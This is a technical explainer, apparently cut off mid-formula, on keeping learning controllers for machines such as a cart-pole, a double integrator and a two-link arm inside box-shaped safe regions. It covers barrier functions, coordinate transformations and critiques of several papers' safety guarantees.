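# Keeping a nonlinear system inside a rectangular safe region while its controller learns online

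## The problem: a box of allowed states and a controller that is still learning

Safe learning control, a field within control engineering and machine learning, studies machines whose controllers must respect safety limits while they improve from data. A drone may have to stay between a floor and a ceiling, and a robot arm between its joint stops. When each limit is a fixed minimum or maximum on one variable, the allowed states form a rectangle, or a box in more dimensions. Keeping a machine inside a box is routine when the machine is well understood, but hard when its controller changes from minute to minute and nobody yet has an accurate model of it. Researchers have tried changing the coordinates, adding a protective term to the control law, filtering actions through a barrier condition, penalizing violations, switching to a certified fallback controller, and planning for the worst model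 error. All six approaches draw on the same few ideas, and a cart with a pole on top is enough to introduce most of them.

### The cart-pole and its four faces

The cart-pole is a wheeled cart on a short track, with a pole hinged to its top. Its state is the list of numbers that, together with the forces still to come, fixes its future motion: the cart's position p and velocity v, the pole's angle θ from the vertical, and the pole's angular velocity ω. The control input u is the horizontal force on the cart. Writing x for the whole state, the motion follows

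dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u,

where f describes what the machine does without any force and g describes what a force adds. Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, call this form control-affine, because u enters linearly even where f and g are nonlinear. In the cart-pole they are nonlinear: gravity topples the pole in proportion to sin θ, and the effect of a push depends on cos θ. Feedback means computing u afresh from the measured state at every moment, and the rule that does so is the control law, or policy.

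Anderson (1987), in *Strategy Learning with Multilayer Connectionist Representations*, simulated a 1 kg cart and a 0.1 kg pole, with a push of 10 newtons to the left or right 50 times a second. A trial ended when the pole leaned more than 12 degrees or the cart strayed more than 2.4 metres from the centre. Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, a standard software benchmark, still uses the same two limits. Written as one inequality per face, the box is

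2.4 − p ≥ 0, 2.4 + p ≥ 0, 12° − θ ≥ 0, 12° + θ ≥ 0.

The benchmark does not limit either velocity, so this box is unbounded in those two directions. A violation is any instant, or any sampled step, at which one of the four expressions is negative.

Anderson's controller consisted of two small neural networks. One of them, now usually called the actor, took in the state and put out a probability of pushing right. The other, the critic, estimated how soon and how often failure would follow from the current state. After each ordinary step the program computed

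r + γV(next state) − V(current state),

where V is the critic's estimate, γ is a discount factor that makes distant failures count for less, and r is −1 at a failure and 0 otherwise. At a failure there is no next state to evaluate, and the middle term drops out. A positive result made the action just taken more likely in future, and a negative one made it less likely. The same number also corrected the critic. Both networks changed while the pole was swinging, and that is online learning: updating the controller, or a model of the machine, from data while the controller runs the machine.

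Over ten runs of 500,000 steps each, Anderson's two-layer networks reached an average of 120,000 steps of balancing per trial. Pushing at random kept the pole up for about 12 steps, or a quarter of a second. But the networks failed about 8,000 times per run while learning, and the failure signal was the only feedback they received. Failures in a simulator do no damage, but on a laboratory bench each one is a fallen pole or a cart hitting the end of its track.

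### Why the box alone is not safe

A set of states is forward invariant under a given controller if no motion that starts in the set ever leaves it. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the test for this property to Nagumo in the 1940s. If the safe set consists of the states where some smooth function h is non-negative, and the gradient of h does not vanish on the boundary, then the set is forward invariant exactly when dh/dt ≥ 0 at every boundary point, meaning that no motion there points out of the set.

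Boxes usually fail this test. On the face 2.4 − p = 0, the rate of change of 2.4 − p is −v, which is negative whenever the cart is moving outwards, and no force can change v instantly. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the everyday example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but is not safe.

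The arithmetic is easiest without the pole. What remains is the double integrator, a mass on a line whose acceleration is the control input:

dp/dt = v, dv/dt = u.

Suppose position and speed must both lie between −1 and 1, and the actuator can supply an acceleration of at most 1 in either direction. A mass at position 0.9 with speed 0.8 is within both limits. Its speed cannot fall by more than 1 per second, so after t seconds its position is at least 0.9 + 0.8t − t²/2, whatever the controller does. Under full braking, the mass crosses the face at p = 1 after 0.14 seconds, still moving at 0.66. It stops after 0.8 seconds at position 1.22, having travelled 0.8²/2 = 0.32.

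The same reasoning gives every state from which rescue is possible. A mass moving right at speed v needs a distance of v²/2 to stop, so it must satisfy

p + v²/2 ≤ 1 when v > 0,

and by symmetry −p + v²/2 ≤ 1 when v < 0. These conditions are also sufficient: full braking stops the mass before the face, and zero force then keeps it at rest for good. The states in the box that meet them form the recoverable set, the part of the box from which some admissible control keeps the system inside for ever. Control theorists also call it the viability kernel or the maximal control-invariant set.

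The recoverable set leaves out two slivers of the box, one at the corner where the mass is far right and moving right, and the other at the opposite corner. Each sliver has an area equal to the integral of v²/2 from 0 to 1, which is 1/6. Their combined area is 1/3, and the box has an area of 4, so they make up one twelfth of the box.

The lost share depends heavily on the actuator. If the greatest available braking is a instead of 1, the stopping distance becomes v²/(2a) and the lost share changes from 1/12 to 1/(12a). This formula holds down to a = 1/4, where stopping from full speed takes the entire width of the box. With weaker brakes, at some speeds the system cannot stop in time from any position, and the lost share is 1 − (4/3)√a, which approaches 1 as a goes to zero.

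| Greatest braking a | Share of the box lost |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4% |
| 1 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 17% |
| 0.25 | 33% |
| 0.1 | 58% |
| 0.01 | 87% |

The double integrator tested in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) falls at the weak end of the table. Its position and speed are limited to 5 and its acceleration to 0.5. Dividing all lengths by 5 turns it into the unit box with a = 0.1, so more than half of the allowed states are already lost. The experimenters chose this system because a numerical solver can compute its true recoverable set, which they could then compare with the set their learner found.

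Such checks soon become impossible for larger machines. The standard method solves a partial differential equation over the state space, and Chen, Jankovic and colleagues (2021), in *Backup Control Barrier Functions*, put its practical limit at about four state variables. The cart-pole has four, and its limits interact. To brake a cart rolling right, the controller must push left, which tips the pole to the right. With Anderson's masses and lengths, a full push against an upright, motionless pole sends it past 12 degrees in about a sixth of a second. A push that keeps the cart within its position limit can therefore break the angle limit, and no one-line stopping formula covers both.

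Designers usually settle for a smaller set that they can prove invariant. Hobbs and colleagues do this for the unit box with the control law u = −p − v, which acts like a spring and a damper. They show that the ellipse 1.2p² + 0.2pv + 1.1v² ≤ 1 is forward invariant and fits inside the box. The ellipse covers 69% of the box, while the full recoverable set with a = 1 covers 92%. Using the smaller set keeps the proof simple, but the controller has to avoid the recoverable states outside the ellipse even though they are safe.

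### The barrier condition

Nagumo's test looks only at the boundary, and by the time a machine gets there it may be too late to act gently. A control barrier function (CBF) spreads the test over the whole safe set. It is a function h of the state, non-negative on the safe set, such that at every state in the set some admissible control achieves

dh/dt ≥ −αh

for a fixed positive number α. Ames and colleagues allow any strictly increasing function of h that passes through zero in place of αh; the straight-line version is the simplest. If the controller meets the inequality at all times, then h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt), so h may shrink towards zero but can never go below it. A large α lets the machine approach the edge fast, and a small one makes it slow down early.

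Digital controllers act at separate steps, and for them the condition becomes

h(next state) ≥ (1 − η) h(current state), with 0 < η ≤ 1.

After k steps, h is at least (1 − η)^k times its starting value, so it again never becomes negative. *State-Action Control Barrier Functions* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same condition with the sign of h reversed and β in place of 1 − η. For a sampling interval T, the continuous-time and discrete-time forms match when η = 1 − e^(−αT).

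For the double integrator, the distance to the face, h = 1 − p, does not work because its derivative, −v, does not contain u. At position 0.9 and speed 0.8, the condition with α = 1 requires −0.8 ≥ −0.1, which is false, and no choice of u can make it true. A force takes time to change speed, and speed takes time to change position. The relative degree of h is the number of times one must differentiate it before the input appears, and for a position limit on a machine driven by forces it is two. *High Relative Degree Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints* (2021) gives the general rule that the constraint function alone cannot be a CBF if the relative degree is two or more and the machine can coast out of the safe set.

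The delay is visible in Anderson's simulation, which computes each new position from the old position and velocity. A push at one step changes the velocity at the next step and the position only at the step after that. If the cart and pole start at rest with the pole upright, a 10-newton push lasting one 0.02-second step has, two steps later, moved the cart by about 4 millimetres and tilted the pole by about a third of a degree.

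The cure for the double integrator is to include the stopping distance. Chen and colleagues give the barrier which, in the unit box, reads

h = 1 − p − v²/2 when v > 0, and h = 1 − p otherwise.

While the mass moves right, dh/dt = −v(1 + u), which now depends on the input u. Full braking, u = −1, makes the derivative zero, which satisfies the condition wherever h ≥ 0, so h is a valid CBF for the right-hand face. The condition permits any admissible control with u ≤ −1 + αh/v. At position 0.5 and speed 0.6, h is 0.32. With α = 1 the mass must already brake at 0.47 or more, while with α = 5 every admissible control is still allowed. At position 0.9 and speed 0.8, h is −0.22, matching the overshoot of 0.22 found above. Full braking holds h at that value until the mass stops at 1.22.

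For machines without a simple stopping formula, the usual remedy is the high-order CBF from Xiao and Belta's *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree* (2019). The designer forms a new function ψ = dh/dt + α₁h, which, unlike h, depends on the speed, and applies the barrier condition to ψ. For the face 1 − p with α₁ = 1, this gives ψ = 1 − p − v, so the permitted speed falls linearly with the distance to the face. Applied to both position faces, the rule cuts off a quarter of the unit box, three times what the braking limit makes necessary. Choosing α₁ = 2 reduces the loss to an eighth, but at speed 1 on the edge of the new set, satisfying the condition takes braking of 2, and the actuator can supply only 1. Xiao and Belta recognise this conflict between barrier conditions and control limits, and their paper includes a way to ease it by penalising the functions that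 serve as α₁.

A box also needs more than one barrier. A single smooth function such as 1 − p² is positive between two opposite faces, but its second derivative is −2v² − 2pu, so the input vanishes again at p = 0. *A model-free approach to control barrier functions for higher-order systems* (2026) contains an example in which this obstacle is unavoidable, because no function both keeps the output within its margin and meets the definition of a high-order CBF. The minimum of the face functions describes the box exactly, but it has kinks where two faces are equally near. The alternative is a separate barrier for each face, which requires the controller to satisfy several conditions at once.

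Spiller, Isbono and Schitz (2025), in *Feasibility of multiple robust control barrier functions for bounding box constraints*, worked out when that is possible for a position with an upper and a lower limit. The upper face puts a ceiling on u and the lower face puts a floor under it. A disturbance of size up to w lowers the ceiling and raises the floor, and the two can cross, leaving no permitted control at all. Starting from a state that satisfies both barriers, the controller always has a choice if the two faces share a value of α of at least

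2w√(2/(La)),

where L is the distance between the faces and a is the braking that remains after subtracting the disturbance. Their example is an aircraft of 1 kg that must stay inside a 20-metre band of altitude while the band itself rises at 1 metre per second. The actuator can supply 5.13 m/s² in its weaker direction and the wind can take away 5, which leaves 0.13. The required α is then about 8.7. An actuator that looks adequate on paper can be very weak once the designer has subtracted everything that might go wrong.

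### Three kinds of promise

"The system stays in the box" can mean quite different things. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, sort safety guarantees into levels of strength, and a slight adaptation of their scheme gives three promises:

- No violation at any time. From every starting state in a declared set, and under every disturbance in a declared range, the state never leaves the box.
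- A bounded probability of an unsafe episode. An episode is one run of the machine from start to reset, and the chance that it contains at least one violation is at most some small number δ.
- A bounded expected cost. Each violation costs something, usually 1 per step outside the box, and the average total per episode is at most a budget d.

Brunke and colleagues state their version of the probabilistic guarantee for each time step separately, so the chance of leaving the box at some point in an episode can be much higher than the chance at any one step. A controller that is inside the box with probability 99.9% at every step could still leave it in as many as half of all 500-step Gymnasium episodes, or in 39% of them if the steps were independent.

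An expected-cost budget gives an even weaker guarantee. With d = 5, a controller may spend five steps of every episode outside the box. It may also stay inside for 99 episodes and spend all 500 steps of the hundredth outside. The budget limits the share of unsafe episodes only when d is below 1. Each unsafe episode has a cost of at least 1, so that share cannot exceed d. Whether such a guarantee is acceptable depends on what a violation does, since a collision is far more serious than a motor running slightly warm for five steps.

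Each guarantee can also cover either the finished controller or all of training. Brunke and colleagues want guarantees during learning as well as afterwards. The practical reason, according to Kushwaha and Biron, is that drones learning in unfamiliar surroundings and machines learning near people can cause damage before training ends.

### What learning adds to the difficulty

Every calculation above used a known braking limit. Suppose the limit is 1 in the model but 0.8 in reality. The state with position 0.5 and speed 1 is on the edge of the recoverable set computed from the model, so a barrier built on the model allows it. But the mass actually needs a distance of 0.625 to stop, so it ends up at 1.125, outside the box. Hobbs and colleagues state that guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real system deviates significantly from it.

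The standard protection is to tighten the constraint by a margin that absorbs the error. If the predicted acceleration may be wrong by up to 0.5, the designer can count on braking of only 0.5, and the lost share of the unit box doubles from one twelfth to one sixth. Learning should reduce the error and so recover some of the lost space. Brunke and colleagues describe the usual approach, which splits the dynamics into a part known in advance and a part estimated from data. But the margin must also cover the error in states the machine has never visited, where there is no data. When the barrier function is also learned, its errors compound the model's, as He, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints*.

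Exploration is the other difficulty. A learner needs excitation, meaning inputs and states varied enough to identify the unknown parts of the model, and this variation carries the state away from the middle of the box. An untrained actor is worse because its choices are close to random, and Anderson's random baseline shows how long such choices keep a cart-pole within its limits. Even once the learner is competent, rewarding speed trains it to go where a small model error does the most harm. For example, the fastest way to move the double integrator from rest at −1 to rest at 1 is to accelerate fully, cruise at the speed limit, and brake at the last possible moment. From the midpoint of the acceleration onwards, this path runs near or along the faces of the box, and its final stretch follows the edge of the recoverable set exactly.

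Each of the three promises is hard to keep for a different reason. To promise no violations at all, the designer needs an error bound that is true everywhere the machine might go, and data cannot supply one without some assumption about how smoothly the dynamics vary or how large the unknown part can be. A promise about probability needs only a bound that holds with high confidence, but the confidence calculation must allow for the learner having gathered the data under its own changing policy. For a promise about expected cost, the designer must estimate an average from a limited number of episodes. If a controller goes badly wrong once in a thousand episodes, a batch of a hundred will show no violation about nine times in ten. The next update also changes the controller, so the batch then contains data only from the old one.

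## Changing coordinates so that the boundary lies at infinity: a two-state system in a box

Control theorists have many ways to prove that a learning controller keeps a state from growing without bound, but fewer to prove that it keeps the state inside a box. The barrier transformation converts the box problem into a boundedness problem by stretching each axis until the box's two faces on that axis lie at plus and minus infinity. The controller learns in the stretched coordinates, which have no limits. As long as the stretched state stays finite, the real state is inside the box.

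*Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Systems with Parametric Uncertainties* (Mahmud, Nivison and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea to two 2009 papers, one by Graichen and Petit and the other by Bechlioulis and Rovithakis. Yang, Vamvoudakis and colleagues combined it with an actor and a critic in 2019. Their method needed an exact model of the machine and persistent excitation (excitation that never dies away). In 2020 Greene and colleagues weakened the excitation requirement by using the model during learning, but the model still had to be exact. Mahmud and colleagues relaxed that requirement with a controller that starts without knowing some of the model's constants and estimates them while it runs.

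### Stretching the axes

For a state variable x with a lower limit a and an upper limit A, the new coordinate is

s = b(x) = log[ A(a − x) / (a(A − x)) ].

The limits must lie on either side of zero, because the controller's task is to bring every state variable to zero, and the formula maps zero to zero. For the interval (−7, 5) it becomes

s = log[ 5(7 + x) / (7(5 − x)) ].

| x | s | Stretch ds/dx | s² |
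|---|---|---|---|
| −6.5 | −3.47 | 2.1 | 12.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.34 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.06 | 1.1 | 4.2 |
| 4.9 | 4.44 | 10 | 19.7 |
| 4.99 | 6.75 | 100 | 45.6 |

Moving from 4.9 to 4.99 adds 2.3 to s, and so does every further tenfold cut in the distance to the face. Outside the box the formula has no value, since it would need the logarithm of a negative number. The inverse is

x = aA(e^s − 1) / (a e^s − A),

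which for (−7, 5) is 35(e^s − 1)/(7e^s + 5). At x = 4, e^s is 55/7, and the inverse gives 240/60 = 4 again. However large s becomes, the result stays below 5, and however negative, above −7.

The model of the machine has to move to the new coordinates as well. Mahmud and colleagues write it as

dx/dt = f(x)θ + g(x)u,

where f and g are known functions and θ is a list of unknown constants, such as friction coefficients. By the chain rule, s changes at the rate of x multiplied by the stretch. The stretch equals (A − a)/((x − a)(A − x)), or in terms of s

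B(s) = (a²e^s − 2aA + A²e^(−s)) / (Aa² − aA²).

Each transformed state variable therefore follows

ds_i/dt = B_i(s_i) [f(x)θ + g(x)u]_i,

with x replaced throughout by the inverse formula. Collecting terms gives ds/dt = F(s) + G(s)u, where F(s) = y(s)θ and y(s) is a known matrix. The new system is still control-affine and still linear in the unknown constants, and the learner relies on both properties.

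The main test system has two state variables:

dx₁/dt = θ₁x₂

dx₂/dt = θ₂x₁ + θ₃x₂ + θ₄x₂(cos 2x₁ + 2)² + (cos 2x₁ + 2)u.

x₁ behaves like a position and x₂ like a velocity. The true constants are 1, −1, −0.5 and 0.5, and the controller's first guess for each is zero. In the new coordinates the first equation is ds₁/dt = B₁(s₁)θ₁x₂. If the position nears 5 while the velocity is still clearly positive, B₁ grows without limit and s₁ reaches infinity in a finite time. The controller must therefore still brake early enough, as in the original coordinates. The transformation only turns a crossing of the face into unbounded growth of s, which the standard tools of stability theory can rule out.

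### How the controller learns

The learner tries to minimise the total cost

J = ∫ (sᵀQs + uᵀRu) dt,

where the matrices Q and R set the price of being away from the origin and the price of control effort. The last column of the table shows how the price of a state rises towards a face. It rises slowly, however, and cannot keep the state inside by itself. The two-state experiment multiplies s² by 10. At that weight, covering the last 0.1 before the face at x = 5, at a speed of 1, adds only about 31 to the total, even though the price at the face itself is infinite. Safety has to come from a proof that s never reaches infinity. A designer may also prefer a cost in the original coordinates, and Mahmud and colleagues allow for this by substituting the inverse formula. A cost of x² then never exceeds 49 in the interval (−7, 5) and puts no special price on being near a face.

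Let V*(s) be the lowest total cost achievable from state s onwards. On the best path, the remaining cost must fall exactly as fast as the machine incurs new cost. This balance is the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation:

min over u of [ ∇V*(s)(F(s) + G(s)u) + sᵀQs + uᵀRu ] = 0.

The bracket is quadratic in u, so setting its derivative to zero gives the best control directly:

u* = −½ R⁻¹ G(s)ᵀ ∇V*(s)ᵀ.

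V* therefore determines the optimal control law. For most nonlinear machines the equation has no closed-form solution, so the learner has to approximate the solution.

The critic approximates V* by a weighted sum of fixed functions of the state, which in the two-state experiment is

w₁s₁² + w₂s₁s₂ + w₃s₂².

The actor uses its own estimate of the same weights in the formula for u*. With both approximations, the bracket no longer equals zero, and its value is the Bellman error δ.

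A one-dimensional example shows how the error guides learning. Suppose ds/dt = u and the running cost is s² + u². The optimal cost is V* = s², and the optimal control is u* = −s. If the critic and actor both use a weight w instead of 1, the Bellman error is (1 − w²)s². At w = 0.5 it is 0.75s², and the positive sign means the critic's estimate of the cost is too low. But when s = 0 the error is zero for every w, so a system that has settled at its target provides no information about the weights.

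Older methods get around this by shaking the machine indefinitely, which is risky inside a box. Bellman-error extrapolation avoids the shaking by using the model, which gives F and G at any state, to compute the error at states other than the machine's current one. In the one-dimensional example with w = 0.5, the learner can compute that the error at s = 2 is 3 while the machine is at rest at zero. Mahmud and colleagues used 100 fixed points in a 4-by-4 square around the origin of the new coordinates. In the original coordinates, these points span positions from −5.1 to 3.9 and velocities from −3.9 to 5.1, which is 57% of the box's area. Nearer the faces, the critic's estimate depends only on the errors along the actual path and the shape of its three functions.

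The critic's weights W_c change according to

dW_c/dt = −k₁Γ(ω/ρ)δ − (k₂/N)Γ Σ(ω_k/ρ_k)δ_k.

The first term uses the error at the machine's actual state, and the sum uses the errors at the N simulated points. The vector ω is the predicted rate of change of the critic's functions, ρ is a scaling factor that keeps the steps moderate, and Γ is a gain matrix that the learner updates by a least-squares rule. The actor's weights move towards the critic's, with correction terms that the stability proof requires. The proof also requires simulated points varied enough to keep the smallest eigenvalue of a certain matrix above a positive constant. Nobody can guarantee this in advance, but the controller can monitor the eigenvalue as it runs, and adding points tends to raise it.

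All of these simulated errors depend on θ, so the controller has to estimate θ at the same time. The obvious way would be to measure ds/dt and solve for θ, but differentiating a measured signal amplifies its noise. Integrating the model from the start of the run avoids the derivative:

s(t) − s(0) − ∫G(s)u dt = Y(t)θ, where Y(t) = ∫y(s) dt.

The controller can compute everything here except θ. It multiplies both sides by Yᵀ and integrates again, which gives X_f = Y_fθ, where Y_f is the integral of YᵀY and X_f the integral of Yᵀ times the left-hand side. The estimate θ̂ then follows

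dθ̂/dt = β₁Y_fᵀ(X_f − Y_fθ̂),

where β₁ is a gain. Once Y_f has full rank, meaning that the data so far can tell all the unknown constants apart, the error in the estimate shrinks exponentially. Y_f can only accumulate, so it never loses that rank. The machine therefore needs a finite spell of excitation at the start instead of an endless one. Control theorists call this kind of estimation concurrent learning, because it uses recorded data alongside current data. In this version the filter stops accumulating when Y_f reaches a preset size.

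### Two simulated machines

The two-state system had to stay in the box (−7, 5) by (−5, 7), starting from (−6.5, 6.5). In the new coordinates the start is at (−3.47, 3.47), outside the square of simulated points. Without control, the velocity would pass its upper limit of 7 within 0.02 time units. Mahmud and colleagues set all the initial weights to one half, so the actor's formula gives a first command of about −53, which immediately drives the velocity down. In the simulation, the state stayed in the box and converged to the origin, and the estimates of all four constants converged to their true values.

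To test the learned controller, Mahmud and colleagues froze the critic's final weights and ran the resulting control law from one starting state. They compared it with a trajectory from GPOPS II, an offline optimisation program. The learned controller's cost was 71.84, and the program's was 72.90. No controller can do better than the true optimum, so the learned controller's 1.5% advantage is probably numerical error, and the two results are best treated as equal. Both figures are for the finished controller and exclude the cost incurred during learning.

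The second machine was a simulated robot arm with two links and four unknown friction coefficients. Each joint angle had to stay in (−7, 5) radians and each angular velocity in (−5, 7). The angle limits allow each joint nearly two full turns, so they hardly resemble the stops on a real arm. The arm stayed within its limits and the friction estimates converged, but the learned controller's cost was 95.15, 64% higher than the 57.87 for GPOPS II. Mahmud and colleagues suspect that the critic's ten functions are the cause. Each was the square of a state variable or the product of two. Nobody knows which functions suit the true cost of a barrier-transformed system, and the transformation tends to make that cost harder to guess.

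They also varied six learning settings one at a time. On the two-state system, five of them hardly affected the cost, which stayed between 71.7 and 72.7, but raising the sixth 200-fold increased it to 81.3. On the arm, cutting k₂, the weight on the simulated errors, from 10 to 1 more than tripled the cost, to 304. Varying k₁, the weight on the error at the arm's actual state, by a factor of 100 left the cost between 93.5 and 95.9. The arm's controller evidently learned mostly from simulated points, so its quality depended on the quality of the model.

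### Where the guarantee stops

Earlier papers on the transformation proved stability in the new coordinates without examining what it implied in the old ones. Mahmud and colleagues supply the missing link. If the transformed motion exists for all future time, then the inverse formula maps it exactly onto the motion of the real machine, which therefore never leaves the box. They also show, with a system of one state variable, that the condition can fail:

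dx/dt = x + x²u, with x between −0.5 and 0.5, and u = −x.

Substituting the control gives dx/dt = x − x³. For any x between 0 and 1 this is positive, so the state drifts upwards and settles at 1, well outside the box. Starting from 0.1, it crosses 0.5 after 1.75 time units. The transformed coordinate is s = log[(0.5 + x)/(0.5 − x)], and it follows

ds/dt = (x − x³)/(0.25 − x²).

As x approaches the face, the numerator goes to 0.375 and the denominator to zero, so s rises from its starting value of 0.41 to infinity at 1.75 time units, when x reaches the face. Nothing unusual happens to x then, and a controller written in the original coordinates would continue as before. s diverges because the control law is too weak. With u = −9x, the equation becomes dx/dt = x − 9x³, the state settles at 1/3, and s never exceeds log 5, or 1.61. A designer who applies the transformation still has to prove,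 separately for each control law, that s stays finite.

For the learning controller, Mahmud and colleagues prove this only locally. If the state, the weights and the parameter estimates all start close enough to their ideal values, they remain bounded and end up near them. Calculating how close they must start was too computationally difficult, so the team chose the critic's functions and the initial weights by trial and error. Bad guesses do no harm in a simulator, but on a real machine each one could lead to a violation. The arm's ten initial weights, which range from 2 to 60, seem unlikely to be a designer's first guess.

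The proof also assumes a fallback controller. Until Y_f has full rank, some other control law, which does not need to know θ, must keep the transformed state within a known bounded set while the actor and critic keep their initial weights. Such a controller would already have solved the safety problem for that period. Mahmud and colleagues reply that no separate controller is needed in practice because the period is so short, lasting about 10⁻⁵ time units for the two-state system and 10⁻⁶ for the arm. But the theorem also requires the smallest eigenvalue of Y_f to be at least 1 at the moment of switching. From the published starting state, the eigenvalues of Y_f after 10⁻⁵ time units add up to only about 5 × 10⁻¹². Noise on a real sensor would hide differences that small. The simulations show that the controller can work from a good start without a fallback, but they do not meet the theorem's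 conditions for guaranteeing that it will.

Another gap is that the theorem places no limit on u, and the first command of −53 shows how much force the method may need near a face. Suppose the actuator in the two-state example could supply at most 5 in either direction. From the same starting state, the velocity would then pass 7 after about 0.03 time units whatever the controller did. The start would lie outside the recoverable set, although s is finite there and the transformation does not reveal the problem. Mahmud and colleagues note that a different penalty on control effort can keep the commands within bounds, but that would not make this start recoverable.

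Finally, the unknown part of the model must consist of constants that multiply known functions. If the model omits a force, the two sets of coordinates no longer match exactly, and Mahmud and colleagues acknowledge that the system could then violate its constraints. For such disturbances, they cite a 2020 extension by Yang and colleagues that treats the disturbance as an opponent in a game.

### Measuring only part of the state

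Many machines have a position sensor but no velocity sensor. Control from such incomplete measurements is called output feedback, and the controller has to estimate the rest of the state. This adds a new danger when the state must stay inside a box, because the estimate may be well inside a limit that the true state has already passed.

Mahmud, Abudia and colleagues (2021), in *Safety aware model-based reinforcement learning for optimal control*, kept the transformation and added a velocity estimator. The estimator runs a copy of the model and corrects it using the difference between the measured and estimated positions in the stretched coordinates. If those positions are 4.9 and 4.99, for example, the difference is 2.3 instead of 0.09. But the designer has to know the whole model exactly, including the constants that the 2020 controller could learn.

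Their two-state test used the same box and a similar system. The state started at (−6, 6), while the estimator started from a velocity of 4. The state stayed inside the box, and the learned controller's cost was 55.82, compared with 55.17 for GPOPS II, which had access to the full state. For a two-link arm with much tighter limits, 1 radian either way for the angles and 2 radians per second for the velocities, the learned controller's cost was 15.27, 31% higher than the 11.68 for GPOPS II.

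The same study gives the clearest evidence that the method can be fragile. The team varied eight settings of the arm's controller one at a time, trying four alternatives to each chosen value, and the simulation diverged in 19 of these 32 cases. Raising one constant by 20%, from 500 to 600, was enough to cause divergence, which is hard to reconcile with the team's conclusion that the method is not sensitive to small changes in the gains. Divergence is also more serious here than in ordinary tuning, because the system is guaranteed to stay in the box only while the transformed state remains bounded.

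*Safe Controller for Output Feedback Linear Systems using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies the same logarithm to linear systems. In *Safe Output-Feedback Adaptive Optimal Control of Affine Nonlinear Systems* (2025), Ogri, Qureshi and colleagues dropped the transformation, partly because it handles only boxes and does not extend easily to incomplete measurements. They kept the actor, the critic and the extrapolated Bellman errors, but worked in the original coordinates. A separate component based on a control barrier function checks each command, so safety no longer depends on the learning having converged.

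The controller does not require f to be known. A neural network estimates f from data, and a state estimator uses the network to estimate the unmeasured variables. The network's last layer adapts continuously by concurrent learning, and the inner layers retrain every two seconds. The learner also replaces its stored data from time to time, because early records contain large estimation errors. Since the true state is uncertain, each command must satisfy the barrier condition at every state within a distance ε of the estimate. The controller selects the command closest to the actor's output that meets this requirement.

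Ogri and colleagues tested this on two systems with two state variables each, measuring only the first variable in each. In one, the state had to stay in the region where x₁ + x₂² ≤ 1. In the other, it had to go around a circular obstacle of radius 0.35. The controller succeeded both times. Without the extra allowance for estimation error, the state left the region in the first test and failed to avoid the obstacle in the second.

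The choice of ε is the weak point. The analysis derives it from bounds on the weights of the true optimal cost, which are unknown, so Ogri and colleagues used rough estimates and warn that these could be too conservative or wrong. In the first test, ε was 0.7, so the theorem requires every state within 0.7 of the initial estimate to be safe, but that estimate was only about 0.36 from the edge of the safe region. The run therefore succeeded without meeting the theorem's conditions, as did the fallback controller in the 2020 study.

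### Adding a coordinate instead of changing them

A barrier state also sends the boundary to infinity, but it works for safe sets of any shape and leaves the original state variables unchanged. The designer takes the function h that describes the safe set and defines a new quantity that grows without limit as h approaches zero, such as K/h for some positive constant K. The controller treats this quantity, minus its value at the origin, as an additional state variable z, and the system stays safe as long as z stays finite. The chain rule gives the rate of change of z.

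Satharasi, Ogri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Adaptive Feedback Control via Barrier States*, combined this construction, due to Almubarak and colleagues, with the same kind of learner. The quadratic cost now covers x and z together, and the critic's functions are the squares and products of all of them. The estimation of θ changes as well. Instead of one running integral from the start, the controller stores a limited number of records, each covering a short stretch of motion:

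x(t) − x(t − T) = (∫Y dt)θ + ∫(f + gu) dt,

where Y is now the matrix of known functions that multiplies θ, and T is the length of the stretch. A new record replaces an old one only if it raises the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix that measures how well the stored data can separate the unknown constants. The information in the store can therefore only improve. No fallback controller appears among the assumptions, but the proof does assume that the store already contains a sufficiently varied set of records.

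The only simulation has two state variables, four unknown constants and a circular obstacle of radius 0.5 centred at (1, 2). Starting from (2.5, 4), the controller steered the state around the obstacle, and the error in the estimated constants fell to zero. Satharasi and colleagues compared their method with a 2023 control barrier function method by Cohen and colleagues, which kept the state farther from the obstacle. The choice of K = 0.01 probably explains much of the difference. With this value, z is only 0.09 at a distance of 0.1 from the obstacle and reaches 1 at a distance of about 0.01, so the cost hardly reflects the obstacle until the state is almost touching it. Satharasi and colleagues describe their method as more efficient than existing barrier-function techniques, but they give no cost figures to support this.

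The benefit of a barrier state is less clear for a box. The designer would need either one for each face or a single one that sums the terms for all the faces, and the simulation includes neither. Each added state variable also enlarges the learning problem. If the critic used all the squares and pairwise products of the state variables, like the six in the obstacle test, a four-variable arm would need 15 functions with a single barrier state and 78 with one for each of its eight faces. The logarithmic transformation adds no state variables, so the arm's critic used ten functions.

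Allowing a wider choice of shapes also makes a theoretical assumption harder to justify. Satharasi and colleagues assume that the optimal cost is a smooth function of the state, which is doubtful around an obstacle. Where the routes to the left and right are equally good, the optimal cost usually has a kink, and the control law jumps from one side to the other. A box has no hole in the middle, so the controller does not have to make this choice.

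## Adding a protective term to the learned control law

A controller that uses the barrier transformation stays in the box only while its learning remains stable, and small changes to its settings can make it diverge. Cohen and Belta (2023) object to this dependence in *Safe exploration in model-based reinforcement learning using control barrier functions*. In such methods, the learned value function, which is the critic's estimate of the remaining cost, also serves as the safety certificate. It is reliable only if the learning converges, which depends on excitation, and in practice nobody can check whether a run will provide enough of it. The guarantee is therefore weakest early in training, when the controller performs worst.

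In this approach, the learner is trained only for performance, and a fixed formula adds a term to every command that pushes the system away from the boundary of the safe region. The safety proof therefore requires the learned command to be bounded, but does not require it to perform well.

### A push that outgrows the danger

The designer starts from a function h that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary, and takes b = 1/h, which is infinite on the boundary. The recentred barrier is

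B(x) = (b(x) − b(0))².

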